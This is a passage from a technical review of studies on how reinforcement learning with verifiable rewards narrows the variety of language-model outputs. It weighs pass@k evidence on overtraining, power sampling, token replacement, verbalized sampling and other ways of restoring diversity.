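| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.377 | 0.774 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, RLVR | 0.546 | 0.774 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B, DPO | 0.508 | 0.784 | 1.27 |
| Olmo 3 7B, RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.14 |

RLVR made the Qwen models' first calculations much less varied but barely changed pass@64. Fewer errors can't explain all of the narrowing, because even among correct GSM8K solutions, the entropy of the 7B model's first calculation fell from 0.89 to 0.29. The first calculation is only a rough guide to method, since two responses can do the same calculations in a different order.

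One GSM8K problem does show what looks like a change of method. Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than he meant to, drops 5 and has 110 left. The Qwen base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The RLVR version never did so in 64 attempts, and used the same kind of equation in 53 of them. Both models solve the problem easily, so pass@64 is 1 for each and doesn't show the change.

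In Olmo 3, by contrast, the RLVR stage raised both pass@1 and pass@64 and only slightly reduced the entropy of the first calculation. The final model still worked backwards on the cookie problem in some responses. Karouzos and colleagues also measured a small effect of RLVR in the same family. The Qwen models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while Olmo 3 had SFT and DPO first. That may be why Olmo 3 kept more variety, but the two families also differ in their data and many other details.

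Zhou and Li also tested whether a model can learn Countdown without narrowing so much. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on up to four different solutions per puzzle from the solver. The fine-tuned model had a coverage of 0.709 and a pass@256 of 0.916, compared with 0.268 and 0.621 for the final GRPO model, but its pass@1 was lower (0.333 against 0.429).

Learning to solve these puzzles therefore doesn't require such a large loss of variety. A program supplied the fine-tuned model with several correct solutions to each problem, an advantage that isn't possible for most tasks. When Zhou and Li continued training it with GRPO, the entropy of its rollouts averaged only 0.085 over the last 100 updates, which suggests that the narrowing had returned.

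### Does training go on too long?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that diversity collapses because training continues on problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each epoch.

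After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new MATH problems stayed at about 72%. By the end, the model solved 64% of the problems in the training batch in at least seven of eight rollouts, up from 16% at the start. The next table shows averages across two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
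| Base model | 26% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points, which leaves anyone who can make many attempts worse off. But about half of the total drop in pass@256 had already happened by epoch 5, while accuracy was rising quickly, so overtraining in this sense can't be the whole explanation.

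Yuan and colleagues go further and argue that most updates are wasted from the start if the aim is a high pass@256. The benefit of a small increase in a problem's success rate p is the derivative of pass@k:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to p is 256 when p is zero and almost zero when p is 1/8. They reason that a problem solved in one of eight rollouts has an estimated p of 1/8, and so a pass@256 of essentially 1. Further training on it can't help the model solve it within 256 attempts, but it can still concentrate probability on the favoured solution.

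The argument's weak step is assuming that a problem solved once in eight rollouts has a success probability p of 1/8. A problem with p = 0.001 has about a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is only 0.23. Among 1,000 such problems, with eight rollouts each per epoch, about eight would be solved in any one epoch, and about 148 would be solved at least once over 20 epochs if p didn't change. Training on those problems could still help a great deal.

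For a typical problem the approximation is good. If every value of p were equally likely beforehand, a problem with one success in eight attempts would have an expected pass@256 of 0.999. The argument fails mainly for very hard problems, which are also the ones that determine whether a model can solve anything new.

It is more common to make the opposite mistake and count a problem as unsolvable when the model can solve it. A problem with a success probability of p = 0.05 per attempt is almost certain to be solved at least once in 256 attempts, but 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. The problems with no observed success therefore include both ones the model can't solve and ones it already can, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

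The derivative also describes how training on a problem benefits that same problem. Practice on a solved problem might help the model solve others, but the measured losses were on problems outside the training set. The formula can't be used to determine which effect is larger, so the argument depends on experiments.

Yuan and colleagues ran an experiment that restricted updates to problems with a chosen number of correct rollouts. Training only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of correct rollouts. These results support the general claim, even though the saturation argument isn't exact.

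### Problems gained and problems lost

Average pass@256 can fall even when the trained model solves some problems that the base model did not. Yuan and colleagues looked for such problems by tracking 976 from three benchmarks outside the training set. The base model solved 711 of these at least once in 256 attempts and failed on the other 265. After 20 epochs, the trained model solved 38 of the 265 and failed on 152 of the 711.

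Chance alone would produce some gains and some losses, because a model that rarely solves a problem may solve it in one set of 256 attempts and not in the next. If training had not changed the model's success rates, gains and losses would be about equally common. The large excess of losses is therefore strong evidence that the model could no longer solve some problems within 256 attempts.

The evidence for new abilities is weaker. Of the 38 gains, 21 had only one correct response and three had five or more, whereas the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times. Yuan and colleagues calculate that if a problem's success rate is unchanged and five successes occur across two equal sets of attempts, the chance that all five fall in the later set is about 3%. Among hundreds of problems, a few such cases aren't surprising. The improvement from training only on apparently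 unsolved problems is better evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves.

### Giving more weight to unsolved problems

Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, sets each problem's weight in training. It starts with a distribution in which every success rate p is equally likely, then updates it with the results of the eight rollouts. The weight comes from averaging the derivative of pass@k over the updated distribution. This avoids treating one success in eight as proof that p is 1/8.

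In the main experiments, the method used k = 16 instead of 256. It gave a problem a weight of 6.0 with no correct rollouts, 2.1 with one, 0.7 with two and 0.2 with three, and left problems with four or more out of the update. The method therefore still trains on some problems that would count as finished under the saturation argument.

When every rollout is wrong, ordinary GRPO has no training signal, because every reward equals the group's average. Gating instead applies a fixed penalty to each wrong answer, which shifts probability from those answers to others. It also builds on W-RF, an earlier method that reduces the weight of correct rollouts to 0.3. The table compares gating with W-RF and two simpler changes to W-RF. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

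| | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% | 7.4% / 53.3% |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% | 9.7% / 53.3% |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% | 9.1% / 53.3% |
| W-RF, leaving out problems with 6 or more correct rollouts | 37.9% / 77.2% | 35.0% / 80.8% | 9.7% / 53.3% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

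On OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, gating kept pass@256 at about the base model's level and scored one to two points lower than W-RF on pass@1. On these benchmarks, it prevented a loss more than it helped the model solve additional problems. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is only three of 30 problems, and Yuan and colleagues trained each method once.

Stopping after five epochs recovers much of the lost pass@256 without a new algorithm. Gating can save some computation during updates, but the program still has to draw rollouts for every problem before excluding any. Yuan and colleagues measured pass@k but didn't count distinct methods.

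## Can sampling from a base model match a reinforcement-learned one?

Base models often catch up with their RLVR versions after hundreds of attempts, but this helps only someone who can check hundreds of answers. A better sampling method might close the gap with fewer answers to check. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested this, but few compared the two models with the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation.

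### Spreading attempts over temperatures

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, compared Polaris-4B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-4B, the model it started from. They tested both on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, allowing up to about 96,000 tokens of context, and sampled Polaris only at a temperature of 1.4. When they sampled Qwen3-4B at a single temperature, extra attempts narrowed its gap with Polaris but never closed it. When they spread the attempts over temperatures from 0 to 1.4, Qwen3-4B solved 27 of the 30 problems, the same number as Polaris. Each model solved one problem that the other missed.

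The two models probably didn't get the same number of attempts. Wu and colleagues report 128 samples per question, but in their main experiments they drew a full set of samples at every temperature above zero. If they did the same here, in steps of 0.1, Qwen3-4B had about 1,800 attempts per problem and Polaris had 128. Spreading Polaris's attempts over several temperatures might have helped it too, but they didn't do this.

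A separate test on AIME 2025 compared more similar numbers of attempts. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3-4B found no further valid solutions when the number of attempts rose from 1,024 to 13,312. Spreading about 12,300 attempts over temperatures from 0 to 1.2 solved two more problems. This is some evidence for mixing temperatures, but a gain of two problems is very small, and a better single temperature might have done as well, as Orly and colleagues found on programming problems.

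Wu and colleagues argue that some hard problems can be solved only at particular temperatures. In their example, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. But if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would still all fail about 13% of the time.

### A "base" model that had already learned to reason

The larger problem is that Qwen3-4B isn't a base model. Its developer, Qwen, lists its training stages as "Pretraining & Post-training", but lists only pretraining for a separate model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Wu and colleagues also ran Qwen3-4B in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers build this mode during post-training and use larger models to train the smaller ones. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) adds that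 the smaller models acquire it through supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which a model generates responses and learns from a stronger model's predictions on them.

HKUNLP's *POLARIS-4B-Preview* (2025), the model's documentation page, gives average accuracies on AIME 2025 of 65.6% for Qwen3-4B and 79.4% for Polaris. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* gives a score of about 10% for Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems, though with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The comparison therefore shows that a model that could already reason well can, with enough attempts, solve as many problems as a version with further reinforcement learning, but not that a model trained only to predict text could do the same.

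Polaris may also have kept more variety than most reinforcement-learned models. *POLARIS*, by An, Xie and colleagues, describes removing problems the model already solved reliably and raising the training temperature from 1.4 to 1.5 over three stages to keep the rollouts varied.

### Sampling whole responses by their likelihood

Power sampling changes the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. It aims to draw a response y with a probability proportional to

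p(y | x)^α

where p is the base model's distribution and α is greater than 1. Responses that the base model already considers likely become even more likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed this as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs no training and no checker.

Low-temperature sampling applies the same power to each token and doesn't look ahead. The difference is clearest in the weight that each method gives to a possible next token:

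power sampling: Σ p(y | x)^α

low temperature: (Σ p(y | x))^α

Both sums run over all responses that continue with that token. In the earlier example, three responses with probability 0.2 each begin with X, and one with probability 0.4 begins with Y. Power sampling with α = 4 makes Y the more likely first token (0.4⁴ against 3 × 0.2⁴), while sampling at the equivalent temperature, 0.25, makes it X (0.6⁴ against 0.4⁴). Karan and Du argue that looking ahead helps with reasoning, where a step can seem plausible but lead only to unlikely continuations.

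Nobody can calculate these sums for a real model, because there are far too many possible responses. Karan and Du approximate the distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that makes repeated random changes to a sample. The program builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. It writes the next block at a low temperature.
2. It picks a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrites everything after it.
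3. It keeps either the new version or the old one, according to a probability based on how likely the base model considers each.
4. It repeats the second and third steps ten times, then moves on to the next block.

The probability of accepting a new version is

min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old | new) / q(new | old))

where q(new | old) is the probability that the rewriting step turns the old text into the new one. If the new text is half as likely as the old, and q is the same in both directions, the program accepts it with probability 1/16 at α = 4. The formula uses only a ratio of probabilities, so the impossible sum over all responses cancels out. With enough rewrites, the samples would follow the intended distribution exactly.

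The rewrites take a lot of computation. With N rewrites per block, blocks of B tokens and a response of T tokens, Karan and Du estimate that the program generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, or 8.84 times as many for their average response of 679 tokens. The estimate is low for such short responses, and adding up the individual steps gives about 13. The ratio grows with response length. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses a different approximation that needs less computation and is typically 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than standard sampling.

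### Results against GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on several benchmarks. The table shows accuracy with one final response per problem.

| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
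| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 for both Qwen models, but a low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement. Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval, but the GRPO models had been trained only on maths problems. The Phi result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO made that model worse at programming.

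They also report that power sampling preserves variety. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k above 1, and higher than the base model's until the two converged at large k. These comparisons give each method the same number of attempts but not the same computation, since each power-sampled response takes roughly ten times as many tokens. Someone with a checker and a large computing budget could reach about the same pass@k by drawing more ordinary samples from the base model.

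The good pass@k is surprising, because exact power sampling should narrow a model's answers severely. In the toy policy, α = 4 raises the odds of A over C from 20 to 1 to 160,000 to 1, whereas ideal reinforcement learning with a perfect checker would leave them at 20 to 1.

### Does the method reach its target?

A likely explanation is that practical samplers don't come close to sampling from the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that at high α, Karan and Du's procedure acts much like a search that accepts a rewrite only if it is more likely than the old text. The paper found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a faster method that develops many partial responses in parallel and periodically copies the likelier ones. In a run with 64 partial responses, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

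If these methods are searches for likely text, best-of-n should work about as well when it ranks responses by the base model's own probability. Talwar and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. Low-temperature sampling scored 63.1%, best-of-n ranked by average log-probability per token scored 67.2%, and Power-SMC scored 70.6%. A variant that kept the four most likely of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens, and copied them to refill the set, scored 70.0%.

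Plain best-of-n therefore recovered about half of Power-SMC's advantage over a low temperature, and the variant recovered nearly all of it. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the shares were about 43% and 80%. This supports their view that selection explains most of the benefit, although the experiment has no reinforcement-learned model for comparison. *When are likely answers right?* is less favourable to best-of-n. Across several models and benchmarks, it finds that methods aimed at the power distribution often give more likely and more correct answers than low-temperature sampling. Best-of-n and other searches for the most likely text also often give more likely answers, but less correct ones.

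Talwar and colleagues also tried to reach the power distribution by training. The power distribution is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning when the reward for a response is proportional to its log-probability under the base model. With α = 4, this training made Qwen2.5-7B produce very short answers, because every extra token lowers the probability of a response. It worked better on the instruction-tuned version, raising MATH500 accuracy to 78.4%, from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling. For the instruction-tuned model, pass@k fell as α increased, as the toy calculation would suggest, although mild sharpening with α = 1.5 raised it at large k.

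Sharpening can also make majority voting worse. Suppose three correct solutions with the same final answer have probability 0.2 each, and one wrong solution has 0.3. With many samples, the correct answer wins the vote by 0.6 to 0.3. Sharpening with α = 4 raises each probability to the fourth power, which gives the correct answer a total weight of 0.0048 and the wrong answer 0.0081, so the wrong answer wins. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling lowered voting accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. The total probability of correct responses can rise even when voting accuracy falls, so a high pass@k doesn't guarantee an accurate vote.

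### A harder test on AIME

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested power sampling on harder problems, with α = 4 and ten rewrites per block, as Karan and Du did. The main models were Qwen3-4B-Base, which is a true base model, and a version of it trained with GRPO. The table gives pass@1 for these and for a larger pair, with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

| | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
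|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling helped a little on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME, where it never clearly beat greedy decoding. It also didn't widen the range of problems solved. With eight attempts at each MATH-500 problem, the 4B base model solved 400 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

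Part of the disagreement with Karan and Du comes from the baseline. They measured power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling without a reduced temperature, which scores much lower than low-temperature sampling. Power sampling beat their own low-temperature results on MATH500 by 5.8 and 7.8 points for the two Qwen models, compared with a gain of about 2.5 points here over sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

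The reinforcement-learned models also differed in response length. In Karan and Du's study, GRPO responses averaged 671 tokens on MATH500, only slightly more than the base model's 600. On AIME, GRPO doubled the average from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, so the model had learned to check and extend its work. Sampling that favours text to which the base model already assigns high probability may not produce such long responses.

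Long responses also make power sampling harder. The AIME experiment used 16 blocks for up to 8,192 tokens, so each block had 512 tokens instead of 192 but still got ten rewrites. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a search for likely text can get stuck in it.

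The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Sharpening helps when the most likely responses are correct, but Qwen3-4B-Base gets AIME problems wrong about 90% of the time. In the toy policy, the most likely response is wrong, and sharpening with α = 4 raises its probability from 0.48 to 0.67. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. But the same models and sampler did better on MATH-500 than on AIME, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. More rewrites or smaller blocks might still improve the AIME results.

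### Borrowing a few tokens

The same study then measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from a small number of word choices. In a method called RL-replace, the base model and the reinforcement-learned model receive the same partial response at each step. If their most likely next tokens differ, the program uses the reinforcement-learned model's. Otherwise, it samples from the base model as usual.

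On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the program replaced about 4% of the tokens. Pass@1 rose from 10.00% for the base model to 18.44%, compared with 19.32% for the reinforcement-learned model. A few replacements can redirect a whole response, because the base model continues from each one. In one example, the base model counted two families of solutions but didn't check whether they overlapped. After the program replaced a section heading with "Wait", the base model found the overlap and reached the right answer.

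The reinforcement-learned model usually opens with "Alright". Making the base model start with this word raised its pass@1 to 13.23%, achieving about 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the base model's most likely first word was often "Assistant", which continues the format of the prompt instead of starting an answer. Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning may therefore come from fixing the format.

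Later replacements mattered more and were harder to imitate. Using the base model's most likely token at the same positions reached only 14.74%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered pass@1 to 4.48%, even though the reinforcement-learned model uses the word nearly six times per response. The base model's uncertainty predicted well where reinforcement learning had changed the next-token probabilities most, but not which token to use there.

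RL-replace also kept more variety in how responses begin. Among 16 responses to a problem, it produced 9.7 distinct openings on average, about midway between the base model's 15.6 and the reinforcement-learned model's 3.2.

### Equal attempts, unequal computation

With 256 attempts per problem, RL-replace solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the reinforcement-learned model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the reinforcement-learned model has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but the interval for its lead over the base model includes zero. A simpler mixture, which generated 92% of responses entirely with the reinforcement-learned model and the rest entirely with the base model, matched RL-replace on pass@1 but solved only 61.5% with 256 attempts. Combining the models within a response therefore seems to help more than using a single model for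 each response.

Changing the reinforcement-learned model's temperature didn't close the gap. Its pass@256 was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. The study didn't test spreading the model's attempts over several temperatures.

However, RL-replace runs two models for every token, and its responses are nearly twice as long as the base model's. The next table uses average response lengths to estimate the compute needed for 256 attempts, with one base-model response as the unit.

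| | Average tokens per response | Models run per token | Approximate cost of 256 attempts | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3,248 | 1 | 256 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement-learned model | 6,504 | 1 | 513 | 61.4% |
| RL-replace | 6,217 | 2 | 980 | 67.5% |

The base model could make nearly 1,000 attempts with the computation RL-replace uses for 256. Its score rose by 9.1 points when the number of attempts doubled from 128 to 256, so one more doubling might overtake RL-replace. With equal computation, the base model may therefore solve the most problems of the three. RL-replace has the advantage of needing fewer attempts, which matters if checking each answer takes a lot of resources. RL-replace also needs a reinforcement-learned model, so it can't replace the training.

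All of these pass@k figures depend on a checker that has the right answer. Majority voting doesn't need one, but the base model does much worse with it. With 16 responses per problem, voting gave the right answer on 20 of the 120 AIME problems for the base model, 29 for RL-replace and 31 for the reinforcement-learned model. A single response from the reinforcement-learned model is right on about 23 problems on average, more than the base model gets right by voting over 16 responses, which together use about eight times as many tokens.

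## Can variety be restored without retraining?

A model that keeps giving the same answer may still be able to give others. The Countdown model that Zhou and Li studied could still finish many solutions that it no longer started. Changing the prompt, the input or the mix of existing weights might therefore bring some of those solutions back. The best-known attempt is a prompt based on its inventors' theory about what annotators like.

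### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that preference training narrows models because people prefer familiar text. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of rated answers. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The response with the higher per-token probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful.

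Their model of the reward adds a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The bonus therefore sharpens the reference distribution over equally good responses, much as power sampling does. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 12.4, so odds of 20 to 1 become about 10^16 to 1.

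That figure greatly overstates the sharpening for long responses, because α was estimated from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two 200-token responses, α must be divided by 200. The exponent is then 1.06, and odds of 20 to 1 become about 24 to 1. If the KL penalty is very weak, the effect is large again. At β = 0.001, the exponent is about 3.9, and the same odds become about 100,000 to 1.

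The bias also can't explain all of the narrowing. On a poem-writing task, the embedding diversity of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before the model had seen any preference data. Some of α may reflect a liking for clear writing, which is easier to predict.

### Asking for several answers at once

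Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several responses in one reply, each with a probability. Their standard prompt asks for five responses, sampled either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10. They reason that a collapsed model still gives its most typical reply, but that the typical reply to this request is a varied set of responses.

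In creative writing, this raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting. But a plain request for five jokes also produces a set, so the table includes that comparison. The first three rows give human ratings, from 1 to 4, of how much pairs of responses differ. The last two rows average results from eight models on 40 questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state", with 100 answers to each question.

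| | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, rated variety | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, rated variety | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, rated variety | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Share of right answers found | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Share of answers that are right | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For jokes and factual questions, asking for a list accounts for over 90% of the gain, plausibly because models tend to avoid repeating themselves within a list, as West and Potts found with random numbers. Asking for probabilities seems to matter more for poems and stories, though the human ratings cover only ten topics and one model for each kind of writing.

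An independent test was less favourable. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for 50 answers to simple questions with a fixed set of right answers. A plain request for all possible answers produced 89.8% of the right ones. Asking for probabilities as well lowered the figure to 84.3%, and the original verbalized sampling prompt reached only 68.6%. With Llama 8B, asking for probabilities raised the figure slightly, from 88.6% to 89.8%. On open-ended prompts, the plain request did better with both models.

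The main drawback of listing is lower quality. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as judge and found that both the plain list and the standard version of their prompt lowered quality, though less so in larger models. Versions that added step-by-step thinking or several turns of conversation could raise quality in those models. Liu and colleagues compared 50 answers requested one at a time with 50 from lists. For a model picked at random from their 18, listing raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8 but lowered the average quality score from 4.9 to 3.7. On another set of prompts, answers in lists were about a third as long as those requested one at a time, which would matter for a long mathematical argument, though perhaps not for the name of a state.

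### Do the stated probabilities mean anything?

The probabilities a model states when asked for a distribution carry some information about the world, but they predict the model's own answers poorly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a test in which 300 separate requests for one travel destination, at a temperature of 0.2, all returned Chicago's O'Hare airport. When asked once for a whole distribution at the same temperature, the model spread its probabilities over 35 airports.

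The probabilities a model states can be close to frequencies in text. Zhang and colleagues asked two models for the probability of each US state as an answer to "Name a US state", and compared the averages over ten trials with how often the states appear in a large collection of web documents. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for equal probabilities. This is only one easy question, and a model might do as well just by giving larger states higher probabilities.

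Stated distributions can also help to predict how people's answers vary. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgments, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to state the distribution of human responses. On text tasks, the stated distributions had a median divergence of 0.11 from the real ones, compared with 0.29 for ten repeated samples of the model's own response. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found stated distributions more accurate for general-purpose models, but less accurate for models built to imitate human behaviour.

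The numbers are often wrong as probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites evidence that the confidences a model gives to several candidate answers often add up to more than 1. How the number is defined hardly matters for variety. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions, including confidence and perplexity, and none was consistently best. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt did produce more varied answers, so the limit works as an instruction to give unusual answers even when the model's estimates are inaccurate.

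### Planning first, then solving

Asking a model for a list of short plans avoids squeezing several full solutions into one reply. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) first ask a model for several approaches to a problem, using either verbalized sampling or a method called GROOT. In GROOT, the model draws a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm and then which data structure to use, and chooses different paths through it. They then give the model each approach in a separate request, as a hidden instruction, and the model writes a full solution.

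The closest test of sampling alone concerned story planning. A plan counted as useful if it lowered a model's perplexity on the real next passage by at least 5%, a fairly low standard. With 16 plans for each of 6,295 passages, ordinary sampling found a useful plan for 31% of the passages, GROOT for 44% and verbalized sampling for 45%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 helped much more, reaching 85% without any planning step, and combining it with GROOT or verbalized sampling gave about the same result.

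The strongest results for planning come after fine-tuning on the sampled solutions, so they don't show the effect of the prompt alone. Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own solutions to hard programming problems, then tested it with ordinary prompts on two other benchmarks. The original model had solved each test problem at most twice in 64 attempts.

| Source of training solutions | Samples per training problem | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
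|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling | 4 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Temperature of 1.5 | 4 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| Temperature of 1.5 | 64 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| GROOT | 4 | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Verbalized plans | 4 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Verbalized plans, wrong solutions only | 4 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Four planned solutions per problem were more useful as training data than 64 sampled at a high temperature. These counts exclude the extra request for plans, but one request can't account for a sixteenfold difference. Planning also produced more correct solutions from the same number of attempts, so some of the gain may come from having more training examples.

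The result for wrong solutions suggests that the approaches themselves are useful. But most attempts at such hard problems fail, so the training set of wrong solutions may have been much larger than the sets of correct ones. Pass@1 also rose sharply, so the model became more accurate on these problems, whether or not it used more methods.

### Random vectors in the input

The format of the input can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Chat models receive each message inside a template of special tokens that mark who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these tokens make responses to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures.

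A model represents each token as a vector. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) extends the input with a short sequence of random vectors that have the same mean and variance as the model's token vectors. Each attempt gets a new sequence. Unlike a higher temperature, this can change which next token is most likely.

The disturbance is strongest at the start of a response. If the input contains L random vectors and n ordinary tokens, the share of attention that goes to the random ones is

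L / (L + n e^g)

where g measures how much more strongly the model attends to ordinary tokens. With L = 20 and g = 0, the share is 17% after a 100-token question and 1% once there are 2,000 ordinary tokens. The model can therefore branch early and then continue with little interference. In measurements on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, attention to the random vectors did fall as the response grew.

*From Noise to Diversity* reports that the method raises pass@k when combined with temperature sampling. The method also found correct solutions to more of the hard problems, and fine-tuning on these solutions improved accuracy even without random vectors in the input.

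Adding random vectors to the prompt has mixed effects on the accuracy of single answers. Placing them after the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 16.7%, a gain of only one problem out of 30. Placing them before the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school maths from 85.8% to 76.3%. The largest gains were in base models given a chat template they hadn't been trained to use. In this setting, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 34.4% to 61.6%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from weakening the influence of an unsuitable template.

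### Blending in an earlier checkpoint

Anyone who saved versions of a model during training can also combine their weights. Zhou and Li did this with their Countdown model, which found many more solutions at step 50 than at step 275. In layers 20 to 28, they replaced each weight with a weighted average of its values at the two steps. They compared this with several other changes on 100 puzzles, with 64 attempts per puzzle.

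| Change to the step-275 model | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Prompt asking for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Step-50 predictions mixed in during reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Late layers blended with step 50 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Half the attempts from the step-50 model | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Blending the layers raised coverage by 37% with no loss in pass@1. The 95% interval for the change in pass@1 runs from −0.009 to 0.065, so the apparent gain could be due to chance. The gain in coverage is more certain, but the blended model still found only about 15% of the solutions.

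Using both models separately gave the highest coverage but lowered pass@1, which matters less to someone who has a checker and wants many solutions. Zhou and Li count the prompt as a failure and mixing the predictions as a success, but the two gains are almost the same size. Only the interval for the prompt's gain reaches zero, and it barely does. The results come from one training run of a 3-billion-parameter model. Users of commercial models also have no access to earlier checkpoints.

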